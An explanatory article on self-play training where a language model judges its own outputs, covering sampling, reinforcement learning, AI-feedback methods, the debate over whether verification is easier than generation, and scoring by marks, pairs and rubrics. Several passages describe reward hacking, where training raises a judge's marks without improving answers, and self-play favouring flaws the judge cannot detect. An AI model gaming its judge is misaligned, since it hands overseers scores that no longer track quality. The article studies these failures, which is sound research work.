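# Self-play for language models with a language model as judge

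## How a language model can learn from its own verdicts

Self-play with a language model as judge is a family of methods for improving a language model using its own judgements. The model writes several answers to a request and judges which are better. An automatic procedure then uses those judgements to change the model or its instructions, and the cycle repeats. These methods are a form of self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a repeated loop as self-improvement if it runs without people annotating or correcting along the way, even if it uses separate teacher models or checking programs. Self-play with a judge has a stricter requirement, that the model that writes the answers, or a copy of it, also judges them.

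A model is the *generator* when it writes answers and the *judge* when it scores or ranks them. Several answers to the same request are *candidates*. The approach rests on the idea that judging a text can be easier than writing it, so a model may be able to pick out its better answers even though it cannot write that well every time.

### Samples, prompts and weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Researchers call this *sampling*. In a letter of complaint about a washing machine that broke down after five weeks, the most probable opening might be "I am writing to", but "On 3 March I bought" also has a chance, as does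 an angrier opening. The early draws matter most because every later probability depends on the words already there, so a letter that opens with the date of purchase tends to continue with the facts in order, while an angry opening tends to lead to more anger. Eight samples from the same model therefore give eight different letters, some plainly better than others.

A setting called *temperature* controls how much the samples differ. If one word is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is sixteen times as likely at temperature 0.5 and twice as likely at temperature 2. Letters sampled at low temperatures are safe and similar, and raising the temperature makes them more varied but also produces more nonsense.

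The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it starts to write, which includes the user's request and, usually, standing instructions from the developer. Changing the prompt shifts the probabilities without changing the model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses prompts this way in its current models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a maximum-effort mode that depends partly on a paragraph placed before the conversation, instructing the model to take no shortcuts and to write out even the hypotheses it rejects.

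*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers it contains, after the main stage of training. In the simplest version, developers collect good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Another version uses *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same request with one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Reinforcement learning* uses a numerical reward instead of example answers. The model samples an answer, some procedure assigns it a reward, and training makes the answer more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower.

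### One round, on one letter

Suppose the owner of a broken washing machine wants a short letter asking the shop for a refund. The model samples eight candidates. For each one, the same model then receives a different prompt, which contains the request and the letter and asks for a critique and a mark out of five. Suppose the marks average 2.5, and in its critiques of the weaker letters the model repeatedly notes that they describe the breakdown at length but never state what the customer wants.

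The owner could stop there and send the letter with the highest mark. This method, called *best-of-N*, samples N candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of evaluation by language models, treats this kind of selection at answering time as one of the main uses of a judge, along with supplying rewards during training. Here, best-of-N takes eight letters and eight judgements to deliver one letter, and the next customer's request requires the same work because best-of-N doesn't train the model.

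The lasting change that takes the least work is to edit the prompt. Since the critiques identify the same fault, the model drafts a line for its own prompt, an instruction to name the remedy the customer wants and a date for it. It samples eight new letters with this line added, and the judge now gives them 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The average has risen to 3.5, so the line stays in the prompt.

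Then come the weights. Developers can fine-tune on the top letter alone, or pair the 5 with the 2 and train on the preference, or hand all eight marks to reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for that last option is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which takes its idea of an "expected" reward from the other candidates. In the formula that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the advantage of a candidate is

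advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Here the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. The best letter gets an advantage of +1.73, the three 4s get +0.58, the three 3s get −0.58 and the worst letter gets −1.73. Training raises the probability of letters with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, while a further term penalises the model for moving far from a fixed reference version of itself. A real round covers thousands of requests, in the hope that the model learns a general habit, such as saying what you want and by when, rather than the text of one letter about a washing machine. The updated model then writes and judges a new batch.

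A round can fail in three places, and the first is the set of candidates. The model learns only from differences between them, so if the eight letters are nearly identical, picking a winner teaches it little. Fine-tuning on winners can make the candidates more alike, because it makes the less favoured ways of writing rarer.

The judge's marks may also be uninformative. If eight quite different letters all receive a 4, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the marks. Something similar happened in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), where a model graded answers out of five and gave so many 4s that the researchers discarded part of the data to even out the scores. A judge that consistently rewards the wrong qualities is worse, because training can then raise the marks without improving the letters, which researchers call reward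 hacking.

Finally, the update can go wrong even when the candidates vary and the marks are fair. The same weights produce complaint letters, condolences and computer code, so a large step that improves one may damage another. It is often hard to tell from the outputs alone whether the judge or the update caused a problem. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using another model's preferences. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had raised no such question. The oddity may have been rare or harmless, since human raters who compared 70 examples blind found no significant difference in quality between the model's summaries and those from a model trained on human preferences.

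### What the rules of a game supply

The word self-play comes from games, where the method has had its clearest successes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only their rules. According to the book *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero then beat the strongest programs of the day, which were Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi, and its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go.

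AlphaZero's network also made judgments, estimating the likely winner from any position, and these estimates guided its search for moves. But the rules of the game determined the final result regardless of those estimates, so if the network had rated a lost position highly, the next update corrected the rating. No such rules determine the quality of a letter of complaint. When a model gives its own letter a 5, nothing in the training loop can check the score. A mistaken preference, perhaps for legal phrases, passes into the next version of the model, which then judges by the same preference.

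Some recent methods borrow the form of a tournament all the same. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a project on models that reason about sound, a copy of the model compares its candidates two at a time. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, as in chess, and a candidate's reward is its average over all its opponents:

reward = (sum of its results against the other K − 1 candidates) / (K − 1).

In a group of eight candidates, one with five wins, a tie and a loss against the other seven scores 5.5/7, or about 0.79. The two candidates in each comparison share one point, so if the judge is consistent about the order of presentation, the group's average reward is always one half, however good or bad the answers are. The scores can therefore rank the candidates but can't show whether the model is improving from round to round. *AudioRSI* also trains on a separate reward for the verified outcome, which it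 adds to these scores.

### Where verdicts come from

That separate reward is an example of an *external check*, a test of quality that does not depend on the opinion of the judge, whether the judge is the model itself or another model. Other examples are the known answer to a sum, a unit test for a program, a proof checker and a human rating. For many requests, the external check tests only part of what matters. A few lines of code can confirm that the complaint letter contains the order number and stays under 200 words, but they can't determine whether it would persuade the shop to pay. The shop's reply arrives weeks too late to use in training.

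*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistics, describes the switch from human to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. Any bias in the judging model's probability can carry over into what the trained model learns.

The choice of judge also matters. If a large model grades a small one, the small one may improve only because it is learning what the large one knows, and the result shows little about self-play. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label summaries for a much smaller version. They then replaced the large judge with one the same size as the model being trained. The large judge had agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, and the small judge agreed on 62.7%, where guessing would give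 50%. Human evaluators still preferred the model trained on the small judge's verdicts to the untrained starting model 68% of the time. The figure with the large judge was 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That small judge was closely related to the model in training, but not identical to it. On a second task, helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model had the same weights, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. This is among the clearest cases in the early literature of a model improving from its own verdicts, though it comes from one task and one small model.

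### How the method came about

Researchers first asked models for criticism rather than for scores. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that larger models could use their own critiques to improve their answers, although people still wrote considerably more helpful critiques. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which described the first training process to run largely on such criticism. They aimed to make an assistant harmless without any human labels for harm. They gave a model requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, had it criticise its response against a written principle, and had it rewrite the response. After several rewrites, they fine-tuned a model on the results. In a second stage, that model wrote two responses to each request, and a model picked the better one according to a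 principle. The researchers used these choices to train another network to score responses, and the scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels for harm, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues named this second stage "RL from AI Feedback", soon shortened to RLAIF, but had not compared it with RL from human feedback on equal terms. Lee and colleagues did so in 2023. When the large judge provided the labels, evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% when humans provided them. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels and 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human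 labels.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also from 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested strong models as judges for a different purpose, comparing finished chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judges also favoured whichever answer came first, and longer answers over better ones. Agreement was still high enough to make model judges standard tools, and using them in training was a small further step.

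In 2024 Yuan and colleagues used one model as both generator and judge, so that training might improve both. By the end of that year a major release had used the idea. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting. Taking six votes per judgement instead of one raised its score on RewardBench, a test for judges, from 87.0 to 89.6.

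By 2026 feedback written by models had become an ordinary part of training at large AI companies. In a January 2026 post on the new constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic says that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped the separate scoring network, trained on human labels, that earlier systems used. Instead, the model in training judges its own answers against *rubrics*, lists of criteria that it checks one by one, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports better results this way, with only a small set of human annotations.

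## Why judging a text may take less than writing it

A model gains from judging its own texts only if its judgments pick out texts that are better than its average one, which requires it to tell good from bad better than chance. Researchers who expect it to do so cite complexity theory, the difference between having information and being able to use it, and the everyday experience of finding faults in work one could not have produced. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to a model judging its own writing.

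### Puzzles, proofs and essays

Checking a filled Sudoku grid takes a few minutes, while filling it can take an hour. The solver must fill 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and a wrong digit often causes no visible conflict until many cells later. The checker only has to look through those 27 groups of nine cells and compare the grid with the printed clues. The difference is far larger when factoring large numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although anyone who has the two primes can confirm them in a split second by multiplying.

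Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Sudoku on ever larger grids is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for solving all such grids would prove that the answer is yes. The question was still open in December 2026, according to that month's Quanta Magazine article *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

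Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether judging a complaint letter takes less work than writing one. The theory concerns the hardest instances of a problem as it grows, and NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked with a precise and quick test. For some problems with a precise test, checking an answer still takes about as much work as finding it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers.

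In mathematics, a precise test can check even a very long proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Nobody had to read the 17 million lines or trust Claude's opinion of them. People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long.

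An essay has no such checker. No fixed rules determine which sentence may follow which, many of its claims depend on facts that aren't on the page, and readers disagree about what makes it good. Wei notes that verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. He adds that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Complexity theory therefore supports the idea behind self-play for puzzles and proofs, where developers often have an external check and don't need a model's opinion, but for prose that idea needs other support.

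### What a model can learn from itself

A theorem of information theory seems to rule the whole method out. Call the facts about the world W, the trained model M, the letters and marks it produces T, and the model after retraining on them M′. Each depends on the world only through the one before it:

W → M → T → M′

For any such chain, the *data-processing inequality* holds that

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M),

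where I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The retrained model can't contain more information about the world than the original did. Random sampling makes the letters differ, but a random draw carries no news about washing machines or the law. An external check breaks the chain, because the result of a unit test or a reply from the shop depends on the world directly.

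Suppose the shop is in Britain. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a buyer can normally return faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. After that, the shop usually gets one chance to repair or replace them first. The washing machine broke down after five weeks, so the customer has probably missed the deadline for an automatic refund. A model whose training data didn't include this rule can write and mark any number of letters without learning it. Another model's training data may have included the rule, but the model may rarely use it in letters because most of the complaint letters it was trained on simply demand the money back. That model may well produce the rule when given a different prompt, such as a question about what the customer is entitled to after 35 days.

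In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer the objection with this second kind of knowledge, which they call hidden knowledge. They accept that a model can't create information by training on its own output, but argue that it can make information it already holds easier to reach, so self-improvement depends on computation rather than new data.

Their simplest example uses no written verdict at all. A language model assigns a probability to any complete answer, which a program obtains by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens or, more conveniently, adding their logarithms:

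log p(answer | request) = log p(token 1 | request) + log p(token 2 | request, token 1) + …

Computing the probability of a given letter takes little computation, but finding the letter with the highest probability can be much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible letters of 200 tokens, far too many to try. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard* in the worst case, which means that a fast method that always worked would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

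A program that always takes the most probable next words can miss the most probable letter. Suppose the model opens the letter with "I am writing to" 60% of the time and with "On 3 March I bought" 40% of the time. After "I am writing to", it continues in one of six equally likely ways, so each of those letters has a probability of 0.10. After "On 3 March I bought", it produces one particular letter nine times in ten, so that letter has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The program will start with "I am writing to" and finish with a letter that has a probability of only 0.10. If it instead draws eight letters at random from the model, the 0.36 letter will be among them about 97% of the time, and the scores will identify it.

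Huang and colleagues call any training *sharpening* if it makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly, whether the rating is a probability, a measure of confidence or a judge's score. The compute-heavy search over many candidates then happens during training, and afterwards a single sample should do nearly as well as that search.

This helps only if the answers a model rates highly are better. Huang and colleagues present this as an assumption, and they tested it by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave more correct answers than always taking the most probable next token. When Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered competition mathematics problems, its correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. But those tasks have definite answers, and the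 training data contains many routes to the same correct sum. It's much less clear that the most probable complaint letter is the most persuasive, since it might just be the most conventional. The NP-hardness result also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how hard the search is for ordinary requests.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) questions whether the usual measure of information is the right one here. That measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the output of a random-number program contains nothing beyond the program and its starting value. An observer with limited computing power can't predict the output at all. The paper defines a new quantity, epiplexity, as the structure that such an observer can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. By this measure, computation can create information. In chess, for example,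 the rules already determine the best move in every position, yet someone who knows only the rules will lose to AlphaZero, which had to gain its skill through computation.

So the data-processing inequality limits what self-play can achieve but doesn't make it impossible. Marking can't supply the 30-day rule to a model that never learned it. A model's verdict on a letter may also be wrong, unlike the result of a chess game, and training on a wrong verdict makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

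### Reading a finished text

The everyday argument is that a judge sees the complete letter and can compare it with seven others, while a generator has to commit to an opening before the ending exists. The judge can also check for one fault at a time, but the generator has to get everything right at once. Suppose a good letter must meet ten requirements, and the model meets each one 90% of the time, independently. Then 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its letters will meet all ten. A batch of eight will contain two or three such letters on average, and a judge can find them by answering ten simple questions about each letter. This calculation is optimistic about the judge, since a model that overlooks a requirement when writing may overlook it again when judging.

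Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that produce work they could not produce themselves, and claimed that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can tell which of two smartphones they prefer without knowing how to build one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds an example closer to a written critique. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if another model identifies the line and the input that triggers the fault, a programmer can quickly confirm it.

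Leike estimates in his essay that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment, separate committees considering the same papers agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers clearly detect something in 12 hours, but their agreement shows that they share a standard and is little evidence that the standard is good.

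In many of Leike's examples, the evaluator also gets feedback from the real world, which a language model judging a letter lacks. Spectators can look at the scoreboard, and customers can hold the phone and see how long the battery lasts. Leike notes that poor products often flood the market when customers can't observe quality themselves, as with nutritional supplements. He leaves open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, and suggests that a reviewer who isn't allowed to run a suspicious program might find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw in it. The judge in a self-play loop for prose also lacks this feedback, since it never learns whether the shop paid after receiving the letter.

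Wei's approach is to ask which tasks give a judge a good chance. He lists five conditions under which a task is easy to verify, and therefore easy to train a model on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

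One of his examples is a problem given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them. The problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size, and it meets all five conditions.

A language model used as a judge brings almost any task closer to meeting three of these. It can mark a letter in seconds, mark thousands at once and give graded scores. It can't make people agree about what a good letter is, and its marks aren't guaranteed to track quality. Its speed and scale let training proceed just as quickly on inaccurate marks as on accurate ones.

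Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he observes that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He acknowledges that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few tasks that could have counted against the law. He also notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. With an answer key, anybody can mark a hard mathematics problem, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. For a letter, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, though someone still has to decide whether the letter meets each criterion.

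### Halting programs and refrigerators

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from a biased set of examples. Problems in NP have, by definition, solutions that are easy to check. The lesson from complexity theory is then only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which Wentworth considers a much less impressive claim.

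His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. A commenter on the post gives a similar example using Cook's prime numbers. Anyone can multiply two primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two.

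Other commenters reply that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. One describes a program that searches all the proofs of ordinary arithmetic for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. Whether it halts is a deep question, but a customer who had asked for a program that halts could answer "try again". Another commenter says the author should supply a proof along with the program, and the checker can send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Likewise, a checker given the product of two primes can ask the author for the primes.

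Rejecting answers the judge can't follow works well for best-of-N, where a loop can discard seven letters out of eight. Some good answers are lost, and training may teach the generator to avoid anything unusual that the judge would have difficulty following. The method also depends on the judge detecting when it can't follow an answer. A judge that gives 4s as freely as the model of Yuan and colleagues will reject few answers.

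Another exchange under Wentworth's post concerns deliberately hidden flaws. A defender of the post argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The opposing commenter answers that others can usually confirm a security flaw quickly once someone points it out, and that this is what matters if AI systems help with the checking. The commenter cites entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, which even laypeople can understand soon after someone explains the trick. A third participant objects that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none remain.

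Self-play can favor flaws that are hard to detect, as a malicious programmer would. If the judge misses a certain kind of flaw, letters with that flaw keep their high marks, and training makes them more common. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the objection to ordinary goods. He believes that if he investigated almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he had not noticed. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier argued over portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow cold air into the room while pumping some of the room's air outside, and warm air leaks in to replace it. Somebody standing in front of the machine feels only the cold air, so the fault doesn't affect what people buy and manufacturers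 have little reason to fix it.

A commenter replies that this is an objection to the wrong claim. People who say that checking is easier than generating usually mean that evaluating something of a given complexity takes less effort than producing it, not that evaluating it is easy. An unnoticed fault in a refrigerator would count against their claim only if building a better refrigerator were easier than finding the fault. The reply seems right, and self-play needs only this weaker claim, because a judge that is often wrong can still choose better letters than chance would. But if the judge is only slightly better than chance, a round of training has little to gain, and any consistent error in the marks can outweigh that gain.

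In the discussion of that post, Wentworth also says that even with more effort he couldn't write a precise test for which refrigerator is best for him, because he doesn't fully understand what he values. For software, he expects that stating exactly what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the program. The Riemann hypothesis is unusual in this respect, since mathematicians agree on its exact statement even though no one has proved it. Most requests for a letter don't include a precise standard, so the judge has to supply one.

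### Correct answers and plausible ones

Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* separates two ways checking can fail. Reviewers may be unsure about a piece of work, in which case they can reject it or ask for an explanation, or they may be sure and wrong, which is more dangerous. The commenter expects the second case to be rare with a good reviewer. That expectation is less justified when the same model is both author and reviewer, because a false belief that leads to an error in the letter can also make the error look right to the judge.

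How far a judge can avoid this depends on where the evidence is. Everything that makes a Sudoku solution correct is in the grid and the clues, so reading them carefully is enough. A letter can look right but be wrong about facts outside it. For example, a letter that demands a full refund within 14 days "as the law requires" includes a remedy and a date, as the model's revised prompt specifies. It's firm, clear and well organised, so a judge asked which of the eight letters is best would probably rank it near the top, even though the 30 days have passed and the shop may be entitled to try a repair first.

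The same model might reject the letter if a prompt asked it how long the customer had owned the machine and what the law allows after that time. Those questions direct the judge to facts it could miss if it went by a general impression of the letter. They help only if the model learned the relevant law in training and whoever writes the judge's prompt thinks to include them.

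## How a model scores and ranks its own outputs

A judge's prompt determines what information the judge uses and what kind of verdict it returns. The same model can return a probability, a score, a choice between two candidate outputs, or a list of the criteria a candidate meets, and these verdicts can disagree about which candidate is best. For prose, judging is usually *reference-free*, meaning the judge receives the request and the candidates but no correct answer to compare them with.

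Suppose the model writes four letters about the washing machine that broke down after five weeks:

- The firm letter gives the purchase date and order number and demands a full refund within 14 days "as the law requires", although the 30 days have passed.
- The plain letter gives the same facts and asks, in clumsy sentences, for a repair or replacement within 14 days.
- The long letter gives every detail of the breakdown in 400 courteous words and hopes for "a satisfactory solution".
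- The angry letter demands the money back by Friday and leaves out the order number.

### Marking one letter at a time

The quickest procedure takes the verdict from a single probability. The prompt contains the request, one letter and a question such as "Is this answer correct?", and a program reads off how likely the model is to continue with the word "Correct":

score = p("Correct") / (p("Correct") + p("Incorrect")).

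If the judge gives its two possible answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, the letter scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This score differs from the probability that the model would write the letter. The judge generates no text, so scoring takes little compute, and two letters rarely get the same score. But the judge can't write out the dates and count the days before it answers. The word "correct" also suits an arithmetic problem better than a letter, and a prompt that asks whether the letter is persuasive may produce a different ranking.

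A judge can instead write a critique and then give a mark from 1 to 10. The critique gives the judge room to work through the dates, and it shows what to fix. The mark is less detailed, so different letters can tie. If the firm, plain and long letters all get 8 and the angry one gets 5, best-of-N has to pick among the first three at random. A program can often break such a tie by averaging the marks the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge would give the firm letter a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 8.2. If the probabilities of the same marks for the long letter are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its average is 7.7.

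Ties are common. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for model judges, reports that judges often give many outputs the same mark and use whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. The paper also describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. For qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, its mark matched the reference label in 38–58% of cases and was within one step of it in 85–93%. Its overall scores were too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Uniform leniency does little harm in reinforcement learning, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Errors of one step are more serious, because several letters from the same model may differ in quality by no more than that.

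### Comparing letters in pairs

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the request and two letters and names the better one, so it doesn't need a scale. But the order of the letters can affect the verdict. Suppose that, in either order, the judge picks the long letter over the firm one, the firm one over the plain one, and each of these three over the angry one. But when it compares the plain and long letters, it picks whichever comes first.

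If the program asks about each pair once and puts the plain letter before the long one, the plain letter beats the long letter, the long letter beats the firm one, and the firm letter beats the plain one. The three letters tie with one win each. If the program puts the long letter before the plain one instead, the long letter beats both of the others.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts two contradictory verdicts as a tie, and a win and a tie as a win. Under this rule, the long letter ranks first with 2.5 points, even though it omits what the customer wants. The firm letter gets 2 points, the plain letter 1.5 and the angry letter 0.

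Adding up points gives a fair ranking if every candidate meets every other. If the program runs only some of the comparisons, a candidate may do well because it met weak opponents. The standard correction is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate i a positive strength a_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = a_i / (a_i + a_j).

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A candidate with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 in two comparisons out of three. Each candidate has only one strength, so the model can't represent a cycle like the one among the three letters and treats it as random variation.

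A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, because a letter drops out as soon as it loses, but the draw can decide the result:

- If the firm letter meets the plain one and the long letter meets the angry one, the long letter beats the firm one in the final.
- If the firm letter meets the angry one and the plain letter appears before the long one, the plain letter reaches the final and loses to the firm one.
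- If the long letter meets the firm one and the plain letter meets the angry one, the plain letter can win the final by appearing first.

A knockout also gives little information about the losers. The second-best letter may be eliminated in the first round, which matters if training uses letters other than the winner.

Scoring N candidates individually takes N calls to the judge. Comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls, which is 12 for four candidates, 56 for eight and 240 for sixteen. A knockout tournament that also uses both orders takes 2(N − 1) calls, or 14 for eight candidates. In self-play, each call runs the model being trained, so comparing every pair can easily take more compute than generating the candidates.

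A model can also rank all the candidates in one call. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then marked all eight answers to a question on five criteria and ranked them, with the models' names hidden and the answers in random order. For 100 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking without the criteria. The judges chose the same top answer 87.1% of the time, but produced the same full order only 16.1% of the time.

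### Checking a list of criteria

A rubric divides the verdict into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion k a weight w_k and have the judge decide whether the answer meets it (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = sum(w_k s_k) / sum(w_k).

For the complaint letters, a rubric might contain four criteria with weights that add up to 10:

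- It asks for a remedy that the shop owes after 35 days (4).
- It says what the customer wants and by when (3).
- It gives the purchase date and order number (2).
- It is polite and under 200 words (1).

The plain letter meets all four criteria and scores 1.0. The firm letter fails only the legal criterion and scores 0.6. The angry letter meets only the second criterion and scores 0.3. The long letter, which won the pairwise comparisons, meets only the third criterion and now comes last with 0.2.

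Suppose the model writes the rubric itself and treats the customer as still entitled to a refund. Its first criterion, with the same weight, is a request for a full refund. The firm letter then ranks first with a score of 1.0, and the plain letter drops to 0.6, below the angry letter.

| Letter | Mark out of 10 | Points from pairs, out of 3 | Rubric with the correct legal criterion | Rubric that requires a refund |
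|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Plain | 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Long | 8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Angry | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Gunjal and colleagues chose weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which they leave out of the denominator, and they set any negative total to zero. If the letter rubric had a weight of −3 for threats or insults, the score of an angry letter containing them would fall from 0.3 to 0. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This produced better models overall than adding up fixed weights, but makes it harder to tell why an answer got its mark.

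Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the others. With 16 candidates and 20 criteria, one request then takes 320 calls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts all the criteria into one call per candidate, which reduces the total to 16.

Each s_k is still a model's judgment and can be wrong, even when the question is narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash check students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and it agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised agreement to 80.7%. A rubric makes such errors easier to find, because a developer can see which criterion the judge got wrong.

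### Who writes the rubric

An expert who writes a rubric adds information to the loop. A consumer lawyer would include the 30-day limit whether or not the model had learned it. A model can easily write its own rubric for every request, but it can only include what it has learned and identifies as relevant.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on health questions using several sources of reward, and tested each version on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained on plain marks from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Training on rubrics that a language model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%, and with reference answers this rose to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Most of the improvement over plain marks therefore didn't require reference answers, and with them the language model wrote rubrics about as useful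 as the human ones.

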